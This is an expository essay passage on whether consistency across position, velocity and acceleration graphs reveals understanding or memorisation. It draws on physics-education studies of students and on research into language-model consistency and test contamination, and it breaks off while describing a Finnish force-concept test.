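# Consistency across linked representations as a test of understanding in physics students and language models

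## The three graphs of free fall and the ways answers can be consistent

Free fall is motion under gravity alone, with no air resistance. Introductory physics courses describe it with three graphs, which show position, velocity and acceleration against time. Each graph limits what the other two can look like, but a student can draw the acceleration graph correctly and pair it with a velocity graph that no object with that acceleration could have. Many in a class of 14 engineering students drew graphs that conflicted in this way, and Montecinos (2014), in *Free fall misconceptions*, concluded that they had memorised the acceleration without understanding it.

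Researchers can run the same kind of check on a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by asking it several questions about one situation and seeing whether the answers could all be true together. The check works on any linked representations, meaning graphs, equations, words or tables that describe one situation and fix or constrain one another. How much it can show about memory and understanding depends on how tight those constraints are and on which of several properties people mean by "consistent".

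### Slope, area and a worked throw

Near the Earth's surface, all objects in free fall accelerate downwards at the same rate, whatever their mass. UCF's *Free Fall*, part of an online textbook from the University of Central Florida, gives the average rate, written g, as 9.81 metres per second squared. If upward counts as positive, the height y, velocity v and acceleration a at time t are:

y(t) = y₀ + v₀·t − ½g·t²

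v(t) = v₀ − g·t

a(t) = −g

Here y₀ is the starting height and v₀ is the starting velocity. The minus signs come from choosing upward as positive. Someone who chooses downward as positive writes a = +g and is equally right, as long as they use that choice in all three graphs. The equations apply on the way up as well as the way down, since a thrown ball is in free fall from the moment it leaves the hand.

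Slope and area connect the graphs, and neither needs calculus. The slope of a graph is how far it rises for each step to the right. On a position graph, the rise is in metres and the step is in seconds, so the slope is the velocity in metres per second. Likewise, the slope of the velocity graph is the acceleration. These two relations make up the derivative link. On a curve, the slope changes from point to point. In *Kinematic graphs and consistency*, a ComPADRE teaching page, the physicist Joe Redish recommends sliding a small triangle along the curve to see how the steepness changes.

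In the other direction, the area under a velocity graph gives the change in position, and the area under an acceleration graph gives the change in velocity. For example, a car travelling at a steady 20 m/s for 3 seconds covers 60 metres, which is the area of the 20 × 3 rectangle under its velocity graph. Areas below the axis count as negative. For graphs made of straight lines, a course page from Oregon State University suggests cutting the area into rectangles and triangles.

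For a ball thrown straight up from height zero at 20 m/s, with g rounded to 10 m/s², the equations become y = 20t − 5t², v = 20 − 10t and a = −10.

| Time (s) | Height (m) | Velocity (m/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | −10 |
| 1 | 15 | 10 | −10 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −10 |
| 3 | 15 | −10 | −10 |
| 4 | 0 | −20 | −10 |

The ball peaks at 20 metres after 2 seconds and returns 4 seconds after launch at −20 m/s, as fast as it left but in the opposite direction. At the top its velocity is zero but its acceleration is still −10 m/s², because if both were zero, the ball would stay there.

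The slope of the height curve should equal the velocity. Around t = 1, the ball rises from 13.95 metres at 0.9 seconds to 15.95 metres at 1.1 seconds. That is 2 metres in 0.2 seconds, or 10 m/s, which matches the table. The velocity graph is a straight line that drops by 40 m/s over 4 seconds, so its slope is −10 throughout, which matches the acceleration. The areas agree too. From 0 to 2 seconds, the velocity graph encloses a triangle with a base of 2 and a height of 20, so the ball climbs 20 metres. The equal triangle below the axis shows that it falls the same distance. The acceleration graph encloses a rectangle with a signed area of −10 × 4 = −40, so the velocity goes from 20 to −20.

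Suppose a student draws the acceleration correctly, as a flat line at −10, but draws the velocity as a V that goes from 20 down to 0 and back up to 20. (This correctly shows the ball's speed, which ignores direction.) In the second half of the flight, the V has a slope of +10, but the acceleration graph shows −10. The area under the V puts the ball 40 metres up after 4 seconds, when it should be back in the hand. A teacher can see that the student's two graphs conflict without an answer key.

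A complete position graph fixes the velocity at every moment, and therefore the acceleration, but an acceleration graph leaves the starting velocity and starting position undetermined. These two values set the two constants that appear in OpenStax's *Finding Velocity and Displacement from Acceleration*, a section of a free physics textbook. A stone dropped from 80 metres has the same flat acceleration graph as the thrown ball and also lands after 4 seconds, but its velocity is −10t, its height is 80 − 5t², and it hits the ground at −40 m/s.

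An examiner can learn little from a correct acceleration graph, because the flat line at −g is the right answer to every free-fall question and a student who has learned nothing else can draw it. The velocity and position graphs depend on the particular throw.

Graphs with plausible shapes can also be inconsistent because of their starting values. In ComPADRE's *Example*, a companion to Redish's page, a toy car moves away from a distance sensor and speeds up at a uniform rate, and the student has to pick its graphs from a set. A student who reasons from shape will pick a position curve that bends upward, a velocity line that climbs steadily and a constant positive acceleration. But the position curve starts out flat, meaning the car was at rest at time zero, while the velocity line starts above zero, so the two graphs cannot describe the same motion.

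### Consistent answers and correct answers

Answers are consistent if they could all be true of the same situation, and correct if they agree with the physics of the situation in the question. Someone who misreads the 20 m/s throw as 10 m/s will draw y = 10t − 5t², v = 10 − 10t and a = −10, with a peak of 5 metres after 1 second. These graphs pass every slope and area check, but the position and velocity graphs are wrong. Correct answers on the same axes must be consistent, so a conflict proves that at least one answer is wrong, although it does not show which.

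That guarantee is useful where nobody knows the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) sets out the general method. An evaluator finds questions whose true answers must be related in a certain way, then checks whether the model's answers are related in that way too. For example, a model's forecast times for the 100-metre world record should never go up from one year to a later one, and an evaluator can check this without knowing what the record will be.

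Passing such a check proves much less than failing it. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang and Gondara (2026) asked models from two leading families financial questions and varied the questions along ten dimensions. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1, and in 77.7% of those the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. A filter based on agreement alone would therefore have let most of the errors through, though this does not mean that consistent answers are usually wrong.

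Agreement is still some evidence that an answer is right, but how strong that evidence is depends on the subject. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put an irrelevant sentence before each question and measured how much the answers shifted. On arithmetic word problems, a randomly chosen right answer was more stable than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92% of the time, averaged over 16 models. On high-school statistics questions, the figure was about 60%, where chance would give 50%.

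### Four kinds of consistency

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. As Keller and Eisenmann explain in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), it breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. It writes an answer by choosing one token after another. Developers train it further to follow instructions, to give answers that human raters prefer and, in many recent models, to write out intermediate reasoning first. A multimodal model also turns images into tokens, so it can take a plotted graph as input. Whatever a model can do with the equations of free fall, it learned in training rather than from rules entered by a programmer.

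Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on language models in *Consistency in Language Models* and found that it has no common definition of consistency. For the free-fall graphs, four kinds of consistency need to be distinguished.

**Across repeated runs.** An identically worded question should get the same answer each time. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Answers can vary even at temperature zero, which is meant to remove the randomness. *GYROval* (2026) cites a test in which the company Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different outputs from 1,000 runs at that setting. The outputs became identical once the engineers used computing routines whose results do not depend on how the system groups requests. Some of the variation between runs therefore comes from the computing system and is unrelated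 to physics.

Answers should stay the same when a question is reworded. A ball "thrown up at 20 m/s" should reach the same height as one that "leaves the hand moving upward at 20 m/s." *Hallucination-R1* (2026) focuses on models that answer a question correctly but fail an equivalent paraphrase, and interprets this as a sign that the model may have the fact but cannot produce it reliably. Such tests need care because a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning.

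**Across equivalent formats.** The equation v = 20 − 10t, its plot and a full table of its values contain the same information, so the answer for the velocity after 3 seconds should be −10 m/s whichever one is used.

**Across derivative links**, the answers should differ. A model can pass tests that use repeated runs, rewordings or equivalent formats by giving the same answer each time, but the three free-fall graphs have to be a parabola, a sloping line and a flat line, with numbers that fit together. This is closer to what Novikova and colleagues class as logical consistency, which requires, for example, that someone who accepts that A implies B and that B implies C also accept that A implies C.

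Each of these kinds of consistency can hold while another fails, so calling a model "consistent" conveys little unless the kind is specified. A model might give the same wrong peak height in every run of a question, but a different height when the question is reworded. A multimodal model might answer every rewording correctly but misread the plot. It might also give the V-shaped velocity as an equation, a table and a plot that all agree, but contradict its own acceleration graph. Derivative links can hold within each run while the runs disagree, as when a model produces three matching graphs for a 20 m/s throw on one attempt and three for a 10 m/s throw on the next.

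### Memorised and understood knowledge

As a working definition, knowledge is memorised if a person or model can reproduce it in the context where they encountered it but does not use it to derive or check related answers. It is understood if they can use it to derive, check and correct related answers, including in new cases. A student who draws the flat acceleration line and then notices that the V-shaped graph is inconsistent with it shows understanding in this sense.

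Both definitions are open to dispute. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and lay out many options for each without defending a single account. Keller and Eisenmann draw on that work to distinguish ability-based from model-based accounts. On ability-based accounts, which include the working definition, good enough performance amounts to understanding, while on model-based accounts understanding depends on suitable internal representations.

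Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, also start from the idea that understanding something means seeing connections, but they look for those connections inside the model. In their account, principled understanding emerges when a model stops relying on memorised facts and develops a compact mechanism that connects them. Three matching graphs are not enough to show this, since a model could have memorised all three. The extreme case is "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that mimics intelligence by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Beckmann and Queloz add that one model can use stored fragments for some tasks and general mechanisms for others, so a finding about free fall may not hold for the model's other tasks.

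Tests borrowed from the classroom may also be invalid for language models. Exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can detect the misunderstandings. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same exam is valid for a language model only if models misunderstand in the same ways. A student who draws the V has probably confused velocity with speed, but the same V from a model might have some other cause.

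"Memorised" is just as hard to define. On the counterfactual definition, which *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) discusses, a model has memorised a text only if models trained without that text do badly on it. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) shows why a definition like this is needed, using a training example that asks for 2 to the power of 100. A model that can do arithmetic could answer correctly without having stored the answer. These definitions concern where an answer came from, while the working definition concerns what the person or model does with it. An answer can be both memorised and used to work out other things, as 9.8 m/s² is by physicists.

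### Contamination

It is often hard to tell where a language model's answer came from, because the training data may contain the test questions or their answers, a problem known as contamination. If the model saw a question in training, it may have worked out the correct answer or only reproduced what it had read. Textbook physics is highly prone to contamination. For example, UCF's page prints the full solution for a baseball that leaves the bat at 24.5 m/s and peaks at 30.6 metres after 2.5 seconds.

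Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, produced the effect on purpose. They trained small models on text containing up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test, and scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. When they reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell to near zero, the level of models that had never seen the test. Their largest model was tiny by commercial standards, and a system that has also learned a good deal of mathematics is unlikely to collapse so completely. For six much larger models, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports an average loss of 7 percentage points when questions from a broad knowledge test used indirect references in place of the original wording. Some of that loss may occur because the indirect wording is harder to follow.

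Training data can contaminate a test without containing the test question itself. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes leaked test items from task contamination, where the model has trained on many examples of the same type. A model that has seen 10,000 school mathematics problems may solve the next one by following a familiar pattern, while a model that had seen three would have to reason. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that match a test question in content but not in wording. They found at least one for every problem in a set of short programming tasks and for about 76% of a set of competition problems. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. Free-fall problems are easy to disguise in the same way. If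 a reworded problem replaces the ball with a stone, a filter that looks for matching text will miss it, even though the solution stays the same.

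## What physics students draw and where their graphs disagree

Like language models, students have usually encountered free fall before being tested on it. Chilean schools teach it in the second year of secondary school, so the engineering students Montecinos tested in 2013 had first studied it about three years earlier. They had since passed a basic calculus course and were in their fourth week of kinematics, which describes motion without considering its causes. They therefore had the mathematics to compare the three graphs.

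### Fourteen students in Valparaíso

The 14 students were in their second year of civil engineering at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Valparaíso. They took the test at the start of a laboratory session on free fall, drawing their answers on blank axes. Part I asked for graphs of position and velocity against time for a small object released from rest, with no air resistance. Part II asked for graphs of position, velocity and acceleration for a small object launched straight up, with T marking the moment of maximum height. Students could choose where to put the zero of height, so Montecinos had to judge each drawing by the student's own axes.

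For the dropped object, 10 students drew position as a parabola, all of them acceptable, and the other 4 drew a straight line. Students did worse on velocity. Twelve drew a straight line, which is the right kind of graph, but only 5 of those lines were acceptable.

Montecinos gives most results as percentages of the class. Converted into students out of 14, the acceptable graphs were:

| Graph | Dropped object | Thrown object, going up | Thrown object, coming down |
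|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Velocity | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Acceleration | not asked | 14 | 14 |

In the incorrect position graphs, 6 students drew the way up as a straight line and 4 drew it as an unacceptable parabola. For the way down, 4 drew a straight line, 4 drew an unacceptable parabola, and 3 kept the object at its maximum height for the rest of the graph. Those 3 students still drew a constant acceleration to the end of the time axis. The V-shaped velocity graph appeared only twice.

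Thirteen students drew the correct acceleration at the top of the flight. Many students in other studies have thought that zero velocity means zero acceleration, and Montecinos notes that this mistake was rare here. But a student who draws one flat line across the whole acceleration graph gets this point right without thinking about it, so the low error rate is weak evidence that the class understood the acceleration at the top.

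After its peak, a thrown object moves just as a dropped object does. Yet the number of acceptable position graphs fell from 10 for the dropped object to 3 for the thrown object's descent, and the number of acceptable velocity graphs fell from 5 to 3. Montecinos concluded that the students saw two unrelated motions. That may be so, but the descent is also harder to draw because it has to join the rising part of the same curve.

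For the whole throw, Montecinos counted about 9 students who got only the acceleration graph right, 2 who got all three graphs right, 1 who got position and acceleration right, and 2 who got none right. Montecinos also found signs in 2 cases that a student had checked one graph against another, but does not describe them.

### How much the counts can bear

Some of the figures conflict. Two students supposedly had no correct graph, but every student drew an acceptable acceleration graph for the way up and the way down, and only one got it wrong at the top. So at most one student could have had an incorrect acceleration graph. If the figures for the separate phases are right, 10 or 11 students had only the acceleration graph correct, instead of 9.

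In a smaller slip, Montecinos reports that 75% of the class drew velocity as a straight line on the way down, which would be 10.5 students, while the chart for the same result gives 79%, or 11 students. None of these errors changes the main pattern, that nearly everyone got the acceleration graph right and most got the other two wrong.

The small size of the class is a bigger limitation. Nine of the 14 students had only the acceleration right, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 87% for the share among similar students. That interval assumes the 14 were a random sample from a larger group, but they were the students in one class.

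Montecinos also reports that 14% of the class, or 2 students, showed "internal consistency", counting only those who drew every graph correctly. This is too strict a measure of consistency. If one of the students who left the object at its maximum height had also drawn zero velocity and zero acceleration from then on, that part of the three graphs would have been consistent, but the figure would still have excluded the student.

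The results for the descent give a better estimate of how many students contradicted themselves, which is at least 7 of the 14. Four students drew a straight position graph, which has the same slope everywhere and so stands for a constant velocity and no acceleration. Three drew a position graph that stays flat at the maximum height, which also stands for no acceleration. All 7 paired their position graph with an acceptable, non-zero acceleration.

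As many as 12 students could have been inconsistent, since only the 2 with three correct graphs are certain to have been consistent. The exact number depends on what the wrong parabolas and velocity lines looked like, but Montecinos published charts of the totals, not the drawings. Students who drew each graph without regard to the others would also produce some mismatches, so the count should be compared with chance agreement, which is how often answers would fit together if they were related only through their accuracy rates.

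### Why the graphs might conflict

At least half the class, then, drew graphs that really conflict. Montecinos attributes the conflict to memorisation. The argument is that a student who knows that acceleration is the slope of the velocity graph should notice the mismatch, so one who leaves it must have recalled the acceleration without understanding it. Montecinos reports no interviews, so the drawings are the only evidence of what the students were thinking.

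One rival explanation is that the acceleration graph is easier to draw. It needs only a flat line on the correct side of the axis, while the position graph needs a curve that bends the right way, peaks at T and comes down again. A student who knows all this may still sketch the curve badly. In *Students' scaling of axes when constructing qualitative graphs*, Condon and colleagues (2024) asked first-year science students to graph situations described without numbers, such as a ball rolling down a track, and concluded that putting a scale on such a graph takes significant mental effort.

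People can also recognise a feature on a printed graph but fail to draw it. In *Pre-service physics teachers' conceptual understanding of kinematics graphs in Tanzania*, Mbwile and Paskali (2025) found this among trainee physics teachers, who could identify where a finished position graph showed an object at rest. In interviews, the researchers described a ball that rolls for 4 seconds, stops for 5 and rolls on for 6. Thirteen of the 20 trainees left the 5-second stop out of their position graphs. One explained that time spent standing still should not count.

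How hard a graph is to draw cannot fully explain the results in Valparaíso, however. A straight line is easier to draw than a parabola, yet for the dropped object, twice as many students drew the parabola correctly as drew the straight velocity line correctly. Many of the students must have misunderstood the velocity itself or how to graph it.

Another possibility is that students do compare their graphs but resolve the conflict incorrectly. Van Zee and McDermott (1987) looked for this in *Investigation of Student Difficulties with Graphical Representations in Physics*. They had students watch a ball roll along a track and sketch graphs of its motion, then compared the methods of students who drew correct graphs ("experts") with the methods of those who did not ("novices").

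The experts went back and forth between their graphs. One drew a positive velocity for a ball that was rolling back, then noticed that his position graph sloped downwards over the same stretch and changed the velocity to negative. Montecinos looked for this kind of check and found it in only 2 cases.

A novice in the same interviews noticed the same mismatch but kept his wrong graphs. He could see that a downward slope on the position graph ought to give a negative velocity, and that the acceleration would then also be negative. But the ball was gaining speed, and he was certain that anything gaining speed has a positive acceleration. Van Zee and McDermott explain that he took negative acceleration to mean slowing down.

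Another student drew an acceleration graph that looked almost the same as her velocity graph. She knew the two should differ, but she drew the same graph when she tried again, and she rated her confidence at 0. Most students who made this mistake without noticing rated theirs between 7 and 10.

On paper, these two students' work would look like that of someone who had never compared the graphs. The first student could use the derivative link but misunderstood what a negative acceleration means. Calling his acceleration graph memorised would miss the mistake he needed help with.

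A single prompt is sometimes enough to change what a student draws. *Chapter 2*, a literature review on a University of Illinois site, describes an interview in which a student called Ann graphed someone's distance from home during a walk to a cash machine and back. Ann brought the line back to the origin because the walker had returned to the start. When the interviewer pointed out that she had labelled the horizontal axis "time", she redrew the graph and became sure of her answer, explaining that time only goes forward. If she had handed in her first drawing on a written test, the marker could not have known that she was able to correct it.

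The track experiments give some support to Montecinos's idea that the Valparaíso class did so well on acceleration because free fall has one well-known answer. A ball on a track with sloping and level sections has a different acceleration on each, so a student cannot answer with one remembered line. When van Zee and McDermott gave a written version of one task to students in a calculus-based course, about 20% drew a sloping acceleration graph where the acceleration was constant. Nobody in Valparaíso made that kind of error for the upward or downward motion. The comparison is loose because the two groups had different teaching and different tasks.

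### Students who expect the graphs to look alike

Larger studies show that many students have a definite but wrong idea of how the three graphs should be related. McDermott, Rosenquist and Van Zee (1987), in *Student difficulties in connecting graphs and physics*, drew on several years of work with several hundred students in a laboratory-based preparatory course. They described two kinds of difficulty, connecting graphs to physical concepts, such as velocity as a slope, and connecting graphs to the real world. Students with the second kind might draw a graph in the shape of the object's path. Later testing showed the same errors in other populations and at other levels of study.

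*Chapter 2* quotes their observation that students who sketched position, velocity and acceleration graphs for one motion often drew all three with basically the same shape. Some did so even after taking measurements, and tried to make the plotted data match. These students were aiming for a kind of consistency, treating the three graphs as though they were equivalent formats.

In *Testing student interpretation of kinematics graphs*, Beichner (1994) introduced the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics (TUG-K), which researchers have since also given to language models. It is a concept inventory, a validated multiple-choice test of a physics concept in which the wrong options match common student errors. Beichner took some of these options from errors found in earlier studies and suggests collecting others by asking students open-ended questions and using their most frequent mistakes.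 The final version had 21 questions on seven skills. After their teachers had covered the topic, 524 high-school and college students took it and scored 40% on average.

About a quarter of them believed that a graph would look the same if it plotted a different variable, such as velocity instead of position. Beichner suspected that they saw a graph as a picture of the event. A photograph of a rolling ball does not change when someone relabels its edge, so a student who sees graphs this way has no reason to expect a new shape. He added that a multiple-choice test could not confirm this and that finding out would take interviews.

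The same expectation appears three decades later. In *Difficulties in non-constant acceleration*, Urrutia, Merino and colleagues (2026) showed Chilean engineering students an acceleration graph and asked them to choose the matching velocity graph. One student reasoned that since the acceleration was a decreasing line, the velocity graph should decrease too.

Something similar may have happened in Valparaíso. On the way up, 6 students drew position as a straight line, the shape that velocity should have, and 3 drew velocity as a curve, the shape that position should have. The published totals do not show whether any student drew both graphs with the same shape. But few students can have copied the shape of the acceleration graph, which was flat while the others sloped or curved.

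Researchers disagree about whether such errors come from misreading graphs or from confusing the physical quantities. *Chapter 2* points out that the two causes are hard to separate because the slope of a position graph gives the same information as the height of a velocity graph. A student who reads the height instead of the slope will give the same wrong answer as one who confuses position with velocity.

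The review suggests that confusion about the quantities is at least part of the problem. It cites work by Thornton and Sokoloff, who asked university students to pick the velocity graph of an object moving steadily. The right answer was a horizontal line, but the most popular choice was a sloping one, which would have been correct for distance. More than 90% of the students could answer questions about distance graphs, so they could read a graph. Another study in the review found that students have more trouble with acceleration than with velocity even when no graphs are involved.

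Beichner designed the TUG-K to test students' understanding of graphs separately from their knowledge of motion, as far as possible. He gives the vertical velocity of a ball tossed into the air as an example of a question that would not belong in the test, because a student might get it wrong for lack of knowledge about projectiles. Montecinos's Part II requires exactly that graph, so a wrong answer can come from a wrong idea of how the object moves, or from a right idea that the student could not turn into a graph.

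### Shortcuts that sometimes work

Two questions on the TUG-K give an object's velocity graph and ask how far it has travelled, which is the area under the graph. In one, the velocity is a constant 3 m/s, and 72% of students answered correctly. The other required an area that simple multiplication would not give, and only 28% answered correctly, while 32% chose the same wrong answer. Beichner concluded that most students who got the first question right had used the formula d = vt without realising that they were finding an area.

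A third question asked only for the method, and 46% picked the option that described finding the area. Some students could evidently recognise the right procedure in words but not carry it out. The hardest of the seven skills was finding a change in velocity from an acceleration graph, with an average of 23% correct. This also requires finding an area, but students have no formula as familiar as d = vt to fall back on.

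Slopes follow the same pattern. When the line passed through the origin, 73% of students found its slope, but when the line or tangent did not, between 21% and 25% did. Many students had divided the height of the graph at one point by the time at that point. For a line that rises from zero to 6 metres in 2 seconds, this gives the correct slope, 3 m/s. For a line that rises from 4 to 10 metres in 2 seconds, it gives 5 m/s, although the slope is still 3 m/s.

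Many future teachers make this mistake too. Mbwile and Paskali gave a 25-question test to 225 trainees at two Tanzanian colleges, and the mean score was 36.5%. In one question, an object moved from 30 to 50 metres between 2 and 6 seconds, and the trainees had to find its velocity at 4 seconds. Most divided 40 metres by 4 seconds and answered 10 m/s instead of the correct 5 m/s. In interviews, 17 of 20 described that method as the way to find a velocity.

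Both shortcuts give correct answers to some questions, so a test made up of those questions would overstate what the students know. The flat acceleration line in free fall is weak evidence of understanding for the same reason. A second question, on which the shortcut and the underlying relation give different answers, shows which one a student is using.

Whether students use a shortcut depends partly on the graph's labels. In *The effect of calculus and kinematics contexts on students' understanding of graphs*, Barniol, Zavala and Dominguez (2024) wrote two versions of a 12-question test. Both versions used the same graphs and required the same reasoning, but one asked about position, velocity and acceleration, and the other about a function and its derivatives. They randomly assigned one version to each of 543 engineering students in Mexico who were completing their first courses in mechanics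 and calculus.

The kinematics group did slightly better, averaging 6.63 correct answers to the calculus group's 5.83, and the groups also differed in which errors they tended to make. On a question about the slope at a point, 38% of each group answered correctly, but 49% of the kinematics group divided the height by the time, while 26% of the calculus group made the equivalent mistake. On a question about an area, 20% of the kinematics group and 11% of the calculus group multiplied the two changes, as in d = vt. The calculus group was more likely to give a slope when the answer was an area.

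Barniol and colleagues think the physical labels prompted students to use formulas such as v = d/t. If they are right, some students who make a mistake on a velocity graph could have handled the same curve with different labels, so the mistake is weak evidence of whether they know what a slope is. Earlier studies had found that students did better in the mathematical version. Barniol and colleagues think the difference probably arose because those studies asked outright for a "slope" or an "area", so students knew which operation to use.

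### From one graph to another

Three of the TUG-K questions come closest to the free-fall check. In each, students see one kinematics graph and choose which of several others describes the same motion. On average, 38% of students answered them correctly. Beichner found that these questions had the highest discrimination indices on the test, meaning they best separated high scorers from low scorers. He took this as a sign that students who could translate between graphs also had the best overall understanding of kinematics graphs.

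That finding gives some reason to think that the links between graphs are a good place to look for understanding, with two qualifications. First, "overall understanding" here means the total score on the same test, which includes the three questions and deliberately leaves out most other physics. Second, the three questions are less alike when measured by the correlation between getting a question right and the total score, which the paper also reports. Their correlations are 0.90 (the highest on the test), 0.82 and 0.64, compared with an average of 0.74 for the whole test.

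The TUG-K also scores each question separately. It records whether a student chose the right velocity graph for a given position graph, but not whether the student's answers to different questions are consistent, which a later test of force concepts examines. Barniol and colleagues left the graph-to-graph questions out of their shorter version because students can answer them by thinking about either slopes or areas, and the researchers wanted to study the two separately.

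Calculus helps students with these graphs, but less than one might expect. In Beichner's sample, students in calculus-based physics courses averaged 9.8 out of 21, still less than half, against 7.4 for those in algebra- and trigonometry-based courses. This fits with the class in Valparaíso, which had passed calculus but still drew a velocity graph whose slope did not match the acceleration.

To study how students use calculus, Urrutia and colleagues divided six open questions, three in algebra and three using graphs, among 467 second-year engineering students at a private Chilean university. Acceleration changed over time in every question, so students could not rely on a remembered constant. In the graph questions, students chose between two possible graphs and had to justify their choice. When going from position to velocity, 25% gave a sound justification, compared with 35% from velocity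 to acceleration and 37% from acceleration to velocity. In the algebra questions, the researchers rated 52% to 55% of answers as correct.

The gap between algebra and graphs is less certain than those percentages suggest, because one of the published solutions is wrong. The question gives a cyclist's position as x = 6t² − t³ and asks when the cyclist returns to the origin. The solution sets the velocity to zero and gets 4 seconds, but the cyclist is then 32 metres away and turning round, and reaches the origin at 6 seconds. Another solution finds the time of minimum acceleration by setting the acceleration to zero, although the acceleration is negative, and therefore lower, before then. The remaining algebra question, on initial position, velocity and acceleration, has a sound solution and a score of 52%, but different students answered the graph questions.

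The researchers also asked 12 students to talk through their answers. Some differentiated whatever function they were given without saying what the result would mean for the moving object. One student, asked to match a velocity graph with an acceleration graph, correctly said that the velocity graph is the derivative of the position graph and that integrating it leads back to position. Urrutia and colleagues still classified the answer as misreading the physical meaning of the graph. The student could recite the derivative relationship but did not use it to choose the right graph, so it counts as memorised knowledge under the working definition.

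## The case that inconsistent answers reveal memorised pieces

Montecinos's explanation of the free-fall graphs assumes that people understand a concept when they can move between its representations, for example from an equation to a graph. On this view, students whose answers contradict each other cannot have made that move, so they must have memorised each answer as a separate piece.

The argument's account of understanding comes from mathematics education. Hitt (2016), in *The Role of the Semiotic Representations in the Learning of Mathematics*, argues that building a concept requires coordinating representations from different systems, and that a badly built concept makes more abstract ones harder to build later. The further claim that inconsistent answers reveal memorised pieces needs its own support.

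### Duval's argument from mathematics

Raymond Duval, a French researcher in mathematics education, makes the strongest claim for coordination. In *How To Learn To Understand Mathematics?* (Duval, 2017), he argues that the core of mathematical activity is recognising one object in two representations whose contents have nothing in common. A parabola looks nothing like the equation y = 20t − 5t², so a learner who has met both still has to find out that they represent the same object. Duval considers this the main obstacle to solving problems for most students.

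Duval calls a system that produces representations a "register". Everyday language, algebraic notation and graphs on coordinate axes are three examples. Solving a problem takes at least two registers, because the solver has to convert the information from its original register into one where the calculation is possible.

One of Duval's examples is a newspaper and its supplement that cost 2 reais together, where the newspaper costs 1 real more than the supplement. A student might call the newspaper's price a and the supplement's price b and write a + b = 2, which is true but not enough. The student also has to see that the newspaper's price has a second description, b + 1. The total then has two descriptions as well, 2 and (b + 1) + b. Setting them equal gives 2b + 1 = 2, so the supplement costs 0.50 and the newspaper 1.50. The algebra is routine, and the hard part comes before it, when the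 student has to recognise the same quantity under two descriptions.

Students who cannot do this can still get answers. According to Duval, many finish lower secondary school able to use formulas only when a problem presents its data in a way that fits the formula. Similarly, Beichner's students found a distance with d = vt but failed on a velocity graph where they had to find a different area.

Duval (2011) explains in *Gráficos e equações* that readers of a graph have to pick out the visual features that matter and know which change in the equation goes with each. In v = 20 − 10t, changing the 20 to 10 lowers the whole line without tilting it, while changing −10 to +10 makes it slope upwards. A student who has memorised the picture and the equation as a pair may not be able to predict either effect.

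Duval thinks that showing students several representations is not enough. In Duval's experience, researchers who follow students for months, instead of testing them straight after the lesson, never find that it works. In the first study, Duval examined whether students could move easily between graphs and equations at the end of a teaching sequence or, better still, at the end of a whole stage of schooling.

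This argument fits some consistency tests better than others. Duval's claim applies directly to equivalent formats, such as an equation for velocity and a plot of the same velocity, which represent one object in two registers. The three free-fall graphs are all in one register and show three different quantities. Getting from one to another means finding a slope or an area, which takes calculation as well as recognition. Duval's argument can be extended to this derivative link, because all three graphs describe one motion and a student has to recognise it in curves of different shapes. However, Duval developed the theory for teaching mathematics up to the age of 16, not for physics.

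### From conflicting answers to memory

Written out in full, the argument from inconsistency to memorisation has seven steps:

1. Anyone who understands a concept can move between its representations.
2. Anyone who can move between them will give answers that fit together, or will notice a conflict and repair it.
3. This person's answers conflict, and the person has left them that way.
4. So this person does not understand the concept.
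5. Some of the conflicting answers are correct all the same.
6. A correct answer that does not come from understanding comes from memory.
7. So this person has memorised the correct answers as separate pieces.

The argument in steps 1 to 4 is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion at step 4 has to reject a premise. Duval and Hitt defend step 1. Step 2 is less secure, because it fails for someone who knows how the graphs are related but cannot draw a parabola, or who never thinks to compare them.

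Step 6 is even weaker, because students can reach correct answers without having memorised them. Beichner's students who found a slope by dividing height by time had never seen that graph, so they worked out the answer using a method that happens to succeed on some lines. A defender can reply that they had memorised the method, which is fair under the working definition because they could reproduce it but not use it to check anything. But "memorised" then covers much more than remembering a flat line at −g.

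Contradictory answers are evidence that someone did not use one piece of knowledge to check another, but they provide little evidence about how memory is organised, so they cannot show that the pieces are *stored* separately.

One way to test the argument is to check whether students' wrong answers agree across representations. They should agree if the students have a connected but false idea. If the students have only separate pieces, their wrong answers should disagree about as often as unrelated answers would. Montecinos's data cannot settle this, because the published "internal consistency" figure counted only students who got everything right.

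### A test that scores agreement apart from correctness

A Finnish test published in 2010 avoids that problem. *Representational Consistency and the Learning of Forces in Upper Secondary School Physics* (Nieminen, 2013), a dissertation, describes how Nieminen, Antti Savinainen and Jouni Viiri adapted the Force Concept Inventory, a widely used test on forces and motion. They wrote two new versions of nine of its questions, which are mostly in words. The new versions keep the same physics and situation but put the answer options in another format: graphs, bar charts, arrows for forces, or motion maps, which mark an object's position at successive moments. The resulting test has 27 questions and takes students about half an hour.

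Each set of three questions earns 2 points if the student picks matching options in all three, 1 point if two match and 0 if none do, whether or not the options are correct. In one set, a truck collides with a car. By Newton's third law, each vehicle pushes on the other with the same force. A student who believes the truck pushes harder can choose that option in words, then the chart with a taller bar for the truck's force, then the diagram with a longer arrow for it. All three answers are wrong, but they match, so the student gets 2 points.

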